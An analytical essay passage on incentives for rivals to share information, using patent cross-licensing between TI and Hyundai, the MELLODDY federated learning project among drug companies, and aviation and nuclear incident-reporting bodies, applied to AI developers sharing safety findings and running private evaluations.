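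A month later the companies settled on about $110 million, spread over ten years. TI still risked giving Hyundai a bargain if Hyundai grew much faster than expected. Hyundai had projected growth of 16% a year and offered $5 million more if it exceeded that. TI refused, partly because other companies tend to find out what their competitors pay and would want the same deal. In the end they fixed the payment and let the term vary. The licence would last until the end of 2000 or until Hyundai's worldwide chip sales from January 1996 onwards reached $3.895 billion, whichever came first.

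The final contract still included a royalty of 8% of sales from 1996, but capped it at between $15 million and $18 million a year. Hyundai would reach the first cap after selling $187.5 million of chips, a small part of its expected annual sales, so in practice it owed a fixed $83 million for the five years.

The contract also limited each side's use of the other's patents to certain products, known as the field of use. It covered chips, test equipment, personal computers and graphics displays, but excluded four technologies, including DMD systems, the tiny movable mirrors that TI makes for projectors. TI probably left these out because it had the most to lose there. Neither company promised that its patents were valid, and neither had to apply for new ones or keep old ones in force.

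Hyundai did grow much faster than expected, and by 1998 it was the world's second-largest DRAM maker. TI said the licence had run out and sued again. Hyundai replied that only products covered by a valid TI patent should count towards the limit. The court rejected this because it would have brought back the product-by-product checks the licence was meant to avoid. A jury awarded TI $25.2 million. Hyundai's two negotiators attended the later hearing on whether TI had misused its patents, but Hyundai didn't call them as witnesses. The account of what each side was thinking therefore comes largely from TI, though the terms of the contract are not in doubt.

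### The gain condition for unequal items

The steel model assumed that both firms' items were equally valuable. If they aren't, each firm has to compare what it receives with what it gives up:

A's gain = R of B's item − ΔR of A's item

B's gain = R of A's item − ΔR of B's item

Suppose A's item has R = 10 and ΔR = 4, while B's has R = 3 and ΔR = 1. In a straight swap, A receives 3 and gives up 4, so it loses 1. B receives 10 and gives up 1, so it gains 9. A will refuse the swap, even though it would make the two firms together better off by 8. If B also pays A more than 1 and less than 9, both gain. A payment of 5 leaves each of them 4 better off.

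In general, some payment will make the exchange worthwhile for both companies whenever the two shared values add up to more than the two exclusivity values. This requirement is much weaker than the one for a straight swap, so companies of very different strength can still reach an agreement.

The payment can fall anywhere between 1 and 9, depending on which company would lose less without a deal. A company with a billion-dollar factory can't easily risk an injunction ordering it to stop production, so it will tend to pay more. A model in *Broad Cross-License Agreements and Persuasive Patent Litigation* (2007) likewise predicts that firms with more money sunk in a technology have less reason to go to court and delay a cross-licence.

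The example also assumes that a shared item is worth the same to both firms. A patent on memory chips is worth far more to a company that sells billions of dollars of them than to one that sells a few, which is why TI looked at Hyundai's sales. When the values differ, each firm should count the other's item at what it is worth to the firm receiving it.

### Ways to settle the difference

Money isn't the only way to compensate A. The table applies four methods to the same example.

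| Method | What happens | A's gain | B's gain | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing payment | B pays A 5 | 4 | 4 | They must agree on a price |
| Bundling | B adds a second item like its first | 2 | 8 | B must have enough to add |
| Tiers of access | A gives only the part of its item with R = 6 and ΔR = 1 | 2 | 5 | Some useful information stays unshared |
| Loose balance over time | Each firm is equally likely to have the better item next time | 4 on average | 4 on average | The firm that gives more now may never get it back |

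Bundling raises the total gain, whereas a payment only moves value from one firm to the other. Each extra item that B adds takes 1 from B and gives 3 to A. Bundling also makes errors in valuation less serious. If a firm misjudges each of 100 equally valuable items by about 50%, and the errors are independent, its estimate for the whole bundle will be off by only about 5%. The errors don't average out this way if the firm overrates everything, or if most of the value lies in two or three items.

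In the most extreme form of bundling, some negotiators simply count patents. Several managers told Hall and Ziedonis that companies bargain over counts because patents are so hard to value. Counting is easy, but it rewards companies for patenting trivial inventions.

Tiers let a firm share the part of an item that it loses little by sharing. In slides on licensing, IBM (2022) lists several contracts that work roughly like this. A "sliver" licence covers one category of patents, a "springing" licence takes effect only if a certain event occurs, and a "guillotine" licence ends when such an event occurs. Hyundai's sales limit was a kind of guillotine. In the example, the part of its item that A keeps back has R = 4 and ΔR = 3. The two firms would still do slightly better by sharing that part too, but only if B paid for it.

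A loose balance needs no price at all, but it does need the firms to take turns at being ahead. Let q be the chance that a firm will have the stronger item in any later round. It loses 1 when it does and gains 9 when it doesn't, so it can expect 9 − 10q per round. If it holds the stronger item now, it can save 4 by taking B's item and keeping its own, after which B never deals with it again. With w as the weight on the next round, as in the steel case, it will share if

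(9 − 10q) × w/(1 − w) ≥ 4.

When the firms are evenly matched (q = 0.5), the weight w must be at least 0.5. A firm that expects to be ahead eight times out of ten needs a weight of 0.8. If it expects to be ahead nine times out of ten, it has nothing to gain from later rounds and will not share, however patient it is. A firm with a lasting lead must therefore receive money or extra items, or give away less.

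### Why secrets are harder to price

Because patents are public, Hyundai could study TI's patents and demand proof of their value before paying. Reading a patent gives nobody the right to use the invention, so TI lost nothing by this and the disclosure paradox hardly arises.

Even so, the prices were approximate. TI accepted about $110 million from Hyundai for its licence. It expected nearly $1 billion in royalties from a ten-year agreement with Samsung, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TI, Samsung Enter 10-Year Chip Accord*. The agreements differed in date and coverage, and Samsung was a bigger company, but nobody could have calculated either figure by adding up the values of individual patents.

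AI developers would find it harder than chip companies did to agree on the value of what they exchange. Most of the safety information they might share is secret, and there are no earlier sales to compare it with. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, which could supply a rough unit of value. But if developers got credit for each finding, some would surely submit several variations on one jailbreak, much as chip companies patented minor inventions.

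Negotiating payment also takes time. TI made its first recorded offer to Hyundai in April 1991, and the two companies signed in April 1993. Hyundai could keep making chips in the meantime. But a developer whose model has a serious flaw needs to know about it within days, and a rival that expects to be paid has a reason to withhold the information until they agree on a price.

The semiconductor practice that carries over best is agreeing on a whole category in advance. When two companies license each other's future patents, neither knows who will invent more, so they don't have to argue over each invention. AI developers could promise to share every attack of a certain kind that they find over the next two years. They would have to trust each other more than chip makers do, however, because a chip maker can look up its partner's new patents, but a developer can't see an attack that its partner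 has withheld.

### Firms with little to offer

A firm with no information to trade can still buy it from a rival. In the example, if B had no item of its own, A would lose 4 by sharing, so B would have to pay between 4 and 10. With B's small item, the range was 1 to 9, so even a modest contribution lowers the least A will accept.

Hall and Ziedonis quote an executive who estimated that a new chip manufacturer would need to spend $100 million to $200 million on licences for basic manufacturing principles, and would learn nothing useful from them. By 1990, TI was collecting about $150 million a year in licence fees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Policy on Patents Scares Smaller Firms* (1990).

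Many companies improved their position by patenting more, and others did so by buying patents. Ziedonis reports that after Hyundai and TI failed to agree on a new cross-licence, Hyundai sued TI over five patents, four of which it had bought from outside inventors. Unlike manufacturers, companies that design chips and pay others to make them had no factory for a court to shut. They used their patents mainly to keep direct rivals out of their markets, and on average they were involved in patent suits at more than twice the rate of manufacturers.

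A small AI developer could also try to earn a place in an exchange, for example by reporting attacks in languages that the large developers rarely test. Paying to join would be harder because nobody has set a price. If it is left out, it doesn't hear about the attack and its users bear most of the risk, whereas a chip maker would face a lawsuit. The larger developers have a selfish reason to warn it for free if an accident at one company would damage trust in all of them. They could give every developer the warning and the repair, and share how they found the flaw only with partners who have something to give back.

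## Drug companies' joint model training: sharing without showing the data

A chip maker can read a rival's patents before paying for them, but drug companies can't safely show each other their laboratory records, because patents don't yet cover most of the compounds in them and a rival could copy a promising molecule. In MELLODDY, a project that ran from June 2019 to May 2022, ten drug companies trained a prediction model on all their records without seeing one another's data. Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020) lists the companies as Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Servier, Janssen, Merck KGaA and Novartis.

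Drug researchers run compounds through assays, laboratory tests that show, for instance, whether a compound blocks a certain protein or is toxic. Testing every compound in every assay would cost far too much, so companies train models to predict the missing results. *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ten companies together had more than 2.6 billion results, on over 21 million compounds and more than 40,000 assays. Only about 100 million of these were careful measurements, the kind the models were mainly meant to predict (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*). Most of the rest came from cheaper screens that test each compound at a single concentration.

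### What each firm kept and what it sent

The method is called federated learning. Copies of the model go to wherever the data are, and only corrections to the model come back. MELLODDY's model had two parts. The trunk, which all ten firms shared, turned a description of a molecule into a set of internal features. Each firm also had its own head, which turned those features into predictions for that firm's assays. Training repeated the same steps thousands of times:

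1. Each firm ran the current model on a small batch of its own data, inside its own cloud account.
2. It calculated how every number in the model should change to make the predictions more accurate.
3. It applied the changes to its head at once and told nobody about them.
4. It disguised the changes to the trunk and sent them to a central server run by Owkin, a French start-up.
5. The server added up the ten sets of changes and returned the total, and every firm updated its copy of the trunk.

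In step 4, the firms disguise their updates using secure aggregation. Each pair of firms agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel when the server adds up all the updates. MELLODDY's firms also added a mask that they all knew but the server didn't, so Owkin couldn't read even the total. The table shows the arithmetic for one number in the trunk, using three imaginary firms.

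| Firm | Its real update | Masks agreed in pairs | Common mask | What it sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | +40 (with B), +17 (with C) | +100 | 162 |
| B | 2 | −40 (with A), +9 (with C) | +100 | 71 |
| C | −1 | −17 (with A), −9 (with B) | +100 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 300 | 306 |

The server receives 162, 71 and 73 and returns their sum, 306. The firms subtract 300 and get the true total, 6, but none of them can tell which part came from whom.

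At the end, each firm received the common trunk and its own head. It could therefore predict results for its own assays better than before, but it got no predictions for a rival's assays and didn't learn what they were. Before uploading anything, the firms had removed the names of assays and their targets and replaced each chemical structure with a fingerprint, a string of numbers that records which fragments the molecule contains.

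### Did every firm gain?

Each firm compared the joint model with one trained on its data alone, using results that had not been used to train either model. Oldenhof and colleagues report that all ten firms improved on all three of the project's measures. Heyndrickx and colleagues are slightly more cautious, saying that each firm improved its "classification or regression models" (classification sorts compounds into active and inactive, while regression estimates a number). An earlier preprint, *MELLODDY* (2022), has "and/or" instead of "or". Under either wording, every firm improved on at least one type of model, but these results are averages over many assays, and a firm could still have done worse on some of them.

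The gains were small. Joint training typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score in classification and 2% in regression. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the scores of the models trained alone as 0.6 to 0.8 for classification and 0.3 to 0.4 for regression, where 1 is perfect. A firm that started at 0.70 in classification would thus have reached about 0.712, and one that started at 0.35 in regression about 0.363. *Paper comment* (2023), a review by a blogger whose former supervisor led the project, puts the largest gains at 12.5% for classification and 4.8% for regression.

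The third measure, conformal efficiency, is perhaps more useful to a chemist. It is the share of compounds for which a model can make a prediction with a stated level of confidence. An interim assessment, *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning*, found a median increase of 5.5%. For the final run, Oldenhof and colleagues report an increase of about 10%, while the cancer review reports 12%. *Paper comment* points out that 5.5% of a million compounds is 55,000, but adds that most of the new confident predictions were that a compound would be inactive. Such predictions can save a firm some unnecessary tests, but they don't identify potential drugs.

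None of this quite settles whether each firm satisfied the gain condition, because the comparison measured only what a firm received. Nobody measured what it gave up, which was the advantage of having nine rivals with slightly worse models. That loss was probably small, since each firm's compounds stayed exclusive and no rival's model improved much. The drug companies also contributed €10 million of the project's estimated €18.4 million budget, according to World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*. That is an average of €1 million each. By comparison, CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, the project's official report to the EU, gives €1.9 billion as the average cost of bringing one drug to market. The firms said they intended to use the models in their own research, which suggests they thought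 the exchange worthwhile.

### Who gained most

The firm with the least data might gain the most, because it has the most to learn from the others. Heyndrickx and colleagues' results give this some support. They found that extra data kept improving the models but by less and less, so a firm that already had a huge collection would gain less from adding more.

Yet size seems to have mattered less than the kind of data. Heyndrickx and colleagues found much larger improvements for assays of safety and of pharmacokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes and gets rid of a drug. Most drug companies run similar tests for these properties because they need the results for every compound, whatever disease they are working on. According to Apheris' *Where ADMET models break, and why federation is the right fix*, the gains were largest where the firms' assays and compounds were most alike,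 and no firm's contribution was valuable simply because it was big. The page's author led AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY, but Apheris now sells federated learning to drug companies and has a commercial interest in the idea that every newcomer's data is useful.

The firms had to decide how much influence each would have on the trunk. By default, every data point counted equally, so firms with more data had more influence. They tried giving each firm a more equal weight, but this produced a worse model. The platform anonymised the scores it displayed, which made it harder for firms to argue about who had gained most.

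### Data that nobody else could inspect

Because the firms couldn't check each other's records for errors, they agreed on a manual for preparing data and ran the same software on their own premises. The software put chemical structures into a standard form, checked that measured values were plausible, combined repeated measurements and dropped assays with too little data. The firms also kept their assays separate, even when two of them were testing the same protein. A rival's odd laboratory method could therefore distort the shared trunk a little, but it couldn't put wrong values directly into another firm's predictions.

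Confidentiality also made it harder to test the joint model fairly. If a molecule in one firm's test data closely resembles a molecule in another's training data, the model looks better than it is. Developers would normally put similar molecules on the same side of the split between training and test data, but *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the similarity between two firms' compounds is confidential. The shared software therefore had to assign each compound from its structure alone, without comparing it with other firms' compounds.

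The best safeguard was that each firm could test the joint model on its own held-out compounds. It knew the true results for those compounds, so it could see within one run whether the joint model predicted them better than its old model did. The firm could keep its old model for any assay where the joint model did no better. This avoids much of Arrow's disclosure paradox, because a firm could judge the value of its rivals' knowledge without seeing it.

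A firm couldn't tell which of its rivals had contributed, because secure aggregation hides free riding as well as honest work. In theory, the project could have calculated a Shapley value for each firm, the average amount by which it improves every possible group of partners. But ten firms can form 1,023 groups, and the project would have had to train a model for each. Without such a measure, the firms could hardly have paid each other for unequal contributions, as chip makers do.

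A firm could thus have uploaded its least interesting data and kept the rest. CORDIS reports that all ten contributed most of their accumulated records, though this is the consortium's own account. Each firm also had a selfish reason to contribute, since a trunk trained without its most interesting compounds would have suited those compounds less well. Oldenhof and colleagues similarly argue that a firm sabotaging the project with false data would hurt its own model more than anyone else's. This reasoning applies only to a firm that wants a good model, and one that had already decided to leave might not care.

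### Could one firm's data leak to another?

Rivals could learn a lot about a company's plans from a list of the compounds it has tested. The consortium therefore concentrated on membership inference, an attack in which someone feeds a compound to the model and looks for signs that it was in the training data. Oldenhof and colleagues, citing *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022), report that the attack was right more than 90% of the time when aimed at a single firm's update. Without the masks, whoever ran the server could have learned a great deal about which compounds each firm had tested.

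The masks hide which firm tested a compound, but an attacker may still discover from the combined model that one of the other nine did. The masks' protection fails if membership changes. If signs of a compound disappear from the trunk when a firm leaves, the compound probably belonged to that firm. MELLODDY required all ten firms to take part in every round, and Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts under which firms may join or leave only in groups.

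Secure aggregation is no use for an exchange between two developers, because each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. With three firms, any two that cooperate can do the same to the third.

The consortium considered differential privacy, a stronger protection that adds random noise during training so that no single record can have much effect on the result, but it made the models unacceptably inaccurate. The firms relied instead on masks, contracts and inspection. An outside company, Cirosec, audited the platform, and each firm's own security staff reviewed the findings and the code. After that, at least three drug companies had to review any change. The analysis assumed that participants would follow the procedure but try to learn what they could from it, which seems fair for ten large companies with reputations to lose.

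The tests can't rule out better attacks later, and every firm still has a copy of the trunk. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) found significant privacy risks in every model and dataset it examined. Compounds from small categories, which are often the most valuable, were especially easy to detect in the training data. The paper studied models open to the public, whereas MELLODDY's stayed with the firms, but those firms are the ones that would want to know which compounds their rivals used.

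Drug companies have carried on with joint training, so they evidently found the risk acceptable. Apheris runs a network of five firms with the same arrangement of shared trunk and private heads. Its *Insights into the unknown* reports that five drug companies jointly trained a model of molecular structure on 20,167 private examples, and that the share of correct predictions of how a drug molecule sits in its protein rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. If that holds up, it is a far bigger gain than any in MELLODDY. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a more lopsided exchange, in which Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models and in return trains those models on their data. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) notes that federated learning can't help where the whole industry has too few observations, as with results from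 patients. Pooling data on serious AI incidents may run into the same problem, since ten developers with two cases each would still have only 20.

### Testing a private model on a private test

AI developers have a related problem with evaluations. Suppose developer B has written 200 secret questions to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and wants to try them on developer A's unreleased model. A won't share its weights, and B doesn't want to share its questions because A could train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through ordinary access, which protects the weights but normally sends the questions to the model owner's servers.

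Federated learning doesn't solve this problem, because the model must stay secret as well as the data. The drug companies hid their data from each other, but they all had the trunk, the shared part of the model. MELLODDY's software could send a model to another organisation and score it on the data there, but the model would then be running on that organisation's own machines. There are three other ways to score a model on another organisation's data.

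| Method | How it keeps both secrets | What A and B must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted host | A third party receives the model and the questions and reports a score | The host's staff and its security |
| Secure hardware | A chip decrypts both inside a sealed area and releases only the score | The chip's maker, the program on it and whoever has the machine |
| Cryptographic computation | Computers work on the model and questions while these stay encrypted | The cryptography and the software that applies it |

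A trusted host is the simplest option. OpenAI's agreement with four outside evaluators suggests that a developer will accept the right organisation as host. However, the host becomes a very attractive target for thieves, particularly if it holds several companies' models.

With secure hardware, A and B first agree on a short program that runs the questions through the model, marks the answers and prints a total. The chip then produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded, a step called attestation. A and B each check the statement against the program they agreed on, and only then send the keys that unlock the weights and the questions. If anyone has altered the program, the statement won't match, and A and B keep their keys. Neither has to trust the other's staff, but a flaw in the chip could expose both the weights and the questions. Someone with physical control of the machine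 has more opportunities to look for such a flaw, so a data centre that belongs to neither company would be a sensible place for it.

Cryptographic computation requires the least trust but the most computing power. Oldenhof and colleagues judged it less practical for large amounts of data, and chose federated learning partly because the extra cost was acceptable (MELLODDY still spent $1.19 million on computing in its third year). Running 200 questions takes much less computing than training a model, but a frontier model is far larger than the drug companies' networks. For now, cryptographic computation probably suits small models, or small parts of a test, such as comparing encrypted answers with an encrypted answer key.

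All three methods have problems. The score itself reveals some information. If B runs all 200 questions and then only 199 of them, the difference shows how A's model did on the missing one, so the two sides have to limit the number of runs. A full transcript would show B far more about the model and show A the questions. But if nobody can read the answers, nobody can tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge, refused to answer or misunderstood the format. Tests of agents, which use software tools and work for hours, are even harder because much more has to fit inside the sealed area.

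A could also cheat by supplying a weaker model than the one it plans to sell. The chip can record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested, but this helps only if someone can later compare it with the model customers are using. To make that comparison, they would need access to A's servers, or A would have to run its product on attested hardware too.

B might have written a bad test, and A can't read the questions to check. B could let A pick 20 of the 200 questions at random and inspect them, then remove those 20 from the test. If 20 of the 200 questions were faulty, A would find at least one about 89% of the time. B would lose a tenth of its test with each new partner and would have to keep writing replacements.

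## Airlines and nuclear plants: pooling incident reports through a third party

The drug companies made sure that nobody, including the firm running the server, could read their records. American airlines and nuclear plants take a simpler approach, giving incident reports to an organisation they trust, which passes on the lessons without identifying the source. This suits incident data because a company that has had a mishap often worries more about punishment and embarrassment than about rivals learning from it.

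### How a pilot reports a mistake

Investigators of a 1974 airliner crash found that people in aviation weren't sharing information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an American pilots' association. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme the next year. It soon decided that people would report more if someone other than the regulator received the reports. So, under an August 1975 agreement, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and the FAA pays for it.

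Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens next:

1. The reporter describes the event and puts a name and contact details on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the name still attached.
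3. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter and ask for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
5. NASA deletes everything else that might identify the reporter or anyone mentioned in the report.
6. It alerts the FAA and others to urgent problems, and publishes regular findings.

Once NASA has returned the strip and removed identifying details from the report, it no longer has the reporter's name and cannot disclose it to anyone. The FAA says that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

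Since NASA publishes its findings, people benefit from ASRS whether or not they report, so it isn't reciprocal sharing in the strict sense. Reporters get something else in return. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone, again except for crimes and accidents. The FAA may still hear about a mistake from another source. Even then, it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the case meets four conditions:

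- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot descends to the wrong altitude on 1 March and a controller tells the FAA. If the pilot reported the mistake to NASA on 8 March, the pilot can prove it with the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but the pilot keeps flying. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this protection. This incentive is more reliable than reciprocity because it works even if nobody else reports anything. It probably also skews the reports towards mistakes that somebody else might have noticed, so the number of reports is a poor guide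 to how often incidents happen.

### How airlines pool their flight data

ASRS collects reports mainly from individuals. The major airlines also had large collections of safety data, which they historically kept to themselves, according to Premium On Safety (2013). In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to combine them. By its own account, ASIAS began with seven airlines and now has over 220 members, including operators of private planes and helicopters.

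The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's 2013 audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, describes how the pool worked when it had 44 airlines. They supplied two main kinds of confidential data: flight recordings and written reports that employees had made to their own airline under a programme meant to spare them punishment. Corporate Compliance Insights explains, however, that an employer can still discipline someone who reports a mistake, unless the report is the only evidence of it. In January 2013 the pool could draw on more than 136,000 employee reports, as well as recordings from over 9 million flights.

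Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company from their data before sending them to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs a research centre for the FAA. MITRE combines the data with public records such as accident databases. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE on how MITRE may store, use and share its data. The early arrangement was more like the drug companies' project, because analysts ran joint queries over data on separate private servers, as the Flight Safety Foundation described in 2008.

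A board from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve each analysis of the pooled data. An airline can view its own data and compare itself with a combined figure for similar airlines, which it could not work out alone. The FAA had only about 70 accounts with access to confidential data, and its inspectors could not use those data to police airlines.

One early study examined reports that cockpit terrain alarms were going off too often in northern California. A single airline would have struggled to tell whether its crews, its aircraft or the local flight paths were responsible. The pooled data helped analysts find other places with the same problem. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group that decides how to respond to such findings, then adopted three safety measures. Small operators may gain most from pooling because, as the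 business aviation association NBAA points out, many of them generate too little data to understand their own risks.

However, MITRE can't make the airlines send good data. Airlines put similar events into different categories. Of the 44 members, 39 supplied pilots' reports but only 24 supplied flight recordings, and another 12 were preparing to. One airline told the auditors that it captured only 60% to 75% of its flight recordings each month because it didn't have enough maintenance staff to download them. In a few cases, airlines collected reports from other staff, such as mechanics, but didn't pass them on. MITRE could see many of these gaps but could only ask the airlines to fill them.

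The ban on inspectors also withholds information that could help them oversee airlines. Of 292 inspectors and analysts who had heard of ASIAS, 216 told the auditors that national trends from the confidential data would help. The FAA had promised to provide these trends by December 2010, then postponed them to December 2015. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still didn't have them. Airlines will share less if an inspector can read their reports, but a national trend doesn't identify any airline, so this restriction seems tighter than it needs to be.

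### How nuclear plants inspect each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of power company chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought the oil industry could learn from INPO, so it described the institute at length in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011).

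At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. At the plant, the team watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and, where possible, saw the plant start up or shut down. INPO therefore relied much less than ASIAS on what each company chose to send. The visiting engineers also took ideas back to their own utilities.

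After an inspection, INPO posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. It also has an event reporting system, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), prepared with INPO.

INPO handles grades differently. It gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president reads all of them out, with names, to the chief executives in a closed room. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% a 2, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated the sites with a 1 and didn't mention the others. So a utility could be frank with INPO without alarming the public, but it couldn't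 hide a poor grade from its peers, who might offer to lend it staff.

Utilities have a financial reason, as well as the fear of embarrassment, to earn good grades from INPO. Nuclear plants insure their property with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly. The insurer's staff may read the grades at INPO's office but don't get copies, and sites with top grades pay lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and it might well lose its cover. None had ever left. Utilities also pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own, so nobody could benefit from the inspections without contributing. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

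Peer pressure could still be slow. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO helped to force out the company's leaders only in 1988, after the plant had shut down. INPO's secrecy towards the NRC is only partial. The two meet four times a year to discuss trends, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

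### Why one accident threatens every operator

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that an accident at one nuclear plant endangers all the others. Operators needed public consent and a government licence, and Three Mile Island had put both at risk even for companies that had nothing to do with the accident. If one utility runs its reactor badly, others may face new rules or a forced shutdown. A utility therefore gains little, or even harms itself, by withholding a safety lesson from another. Von Hippel had briefly suggested the same about hazard information in general.

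This can be put into the model from the steel case by splitting the exclusivity value into parts:

ΔR = e + c − n × d × L

Here e is what the first firm earns by staying ahead, c is what it loses if others link it to the incident, and n is the number of other firms that receive the lesson. The lesson lowers each recipient's chance of an accident by d, and an accident at any of them would cost the first firm L. If L is $5 billion and a lesson from a minor event lowers the chance of an accident by one in a million, each recipient saves the first firm $5,000 on average. These figures are hypothetical, as are the others in the table.

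| How a utility shares the lesson | e | c | n × d × L | ΔR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With one other utility, under its own name | $0 | $300,000 | $5,000 | $295,000 |
| With 25 others, under its own name | $0 | $300,000 | $125,000 | $175,000 |
| With 25 others, without its name | $0 | $20,000 | $125,000 | −$105,000 |
| The same, but it profits from being ahead | $200,000 | $20,000 | $125,000 | $95,000 |

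In this example, sharing benefits the firm overall only when a large group receives the lesson and nobody knows where it came from. An intermediary can provide both conditions, unlike a private trade between two engineers. In the last row, the firm loses by sharing, so it would need something in return.

The argument is weaker for airlines. A crash may frighten people off flying, but it may also send passengers to other airlines. Still, the political response affects them all. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, and the following year a White House commission told the FAA to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within a decade.

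### Did pooling reduce accidents?

MITRE claims an 80% reduction in accidents for the partners in ASIAS, but that reduction appears to predate ASIAS. According to ASIAS's own timeline, CAST set a goal in 1997 of cutting fatal accidents by 80%, and in autumn 2007, just as ASIAS was starting, it reported that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%. If MITRE means this drop, ASIAS did not contribute to it. ASRS may have helped, but it had already been running for more than 20 years when CAST set the goal, so it doesn't easily explain a sudden improvement. CAST itself worked mostly by studying past crashes and choosing measures that would have prevented them.

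A more modest way to judge ASIAS is to count its results. According to the 2013 audit, CAST had identified 76 safety measures since 2007, and five of them, about 7%, resulted from ASIAS's confidential data. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* puts the number at 19, presumably at a later date. Some results were very specific. In 2022, after a decade of work on collision risk at Denver, the airport adopted an approach to one runway at a three-degree angle, which keeps arriving planes further from those landing on the next runway.

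Nobody can say how many accidents these measures prevented, and much else changed in the same years. After a Colgan Air crash in 2009, for example, the FAA launched ten initiatives, several on pilots' training and past records. ASIAS has also been slow to become the early warning system the FAA wanted. Its predictive tools were due by 2018 under the 2013 plan, but by 2021 the FAA didn't expect to integrate them fully until 2025. ASIAS didn't study the Boeing 737 MAX for faults in the control of its tail until 2019, after the first of the model's two fatal crashes, though both crashes involved foreign airlines.

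The nuclear evidence is even harder to interpret because the government was acting at the same time as the industry. *Changing Business as Usual* says that the industry transformed its safety culture, "reportedly with significant, positive results". But *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes strict new safety standards from federal officials as well as the industry, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* adds that enforcement also increased.

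Meltdowns are too rare for a count of them to show whether pooling incident reports makes plants safer. If 100 reactors each had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, they would have a 37% chance of getting through a decade without one. If pooling halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61%. A decade without an accident could easily happen whether or not pooling works. Evidence for INPO therefore has to come from smaller signs, such as the problems its inspectors find and whether plants fix them. These signs give good reason to think that INPO helps, but they don't show by how much.

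### Would it work for AI developers?

The Frontier Model Forum names aviation and nuclear energy as industries to learn from, but both had advantages that AI developers lack. When INPO began, most utilities still served separate regions. Airlines do compete, but mainly on fares and routes. In the model's terms, e was close to zero for a safety lesson. Frontier developers compete on what their models can do, and an incident report may reveal an ability that rivals didn't know about.

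Electricity markets could in principle show how much this matters, because several American states began letting power companies compete in the late 1990s. If competition discourages sharing, nuclear plants in those states should have become less open with each other, but there seems to be no good published evidence either way. INPO membership is weak evidence of continued openness. All the utilities were still members in 2011, but they could have lost their insurance by leaving, and a member can share less without leaving. Any effect may also have been small, because one reactor supplies a small part of a regional market, so a utility that helps another plant run better barely lowers the price of its own electricity. AI developers are few and often sell to the same customers, so they have more to lose by sharing.

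The oil industry may resemble AI developers more closely on this point. When the oil spill commission cited INPO as a model, the Oil & Gas Journal objected that oil companies would worry about exposing proprietary information, and that cooperation between them raised antitrust concerns that are less of a problem for regulated utilities. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* added that there are more oil companies than nuclear utilities and that their technology varies more. Frontier developers are few, like the utilities, but they guard their methods at least as closely as oil companies do.

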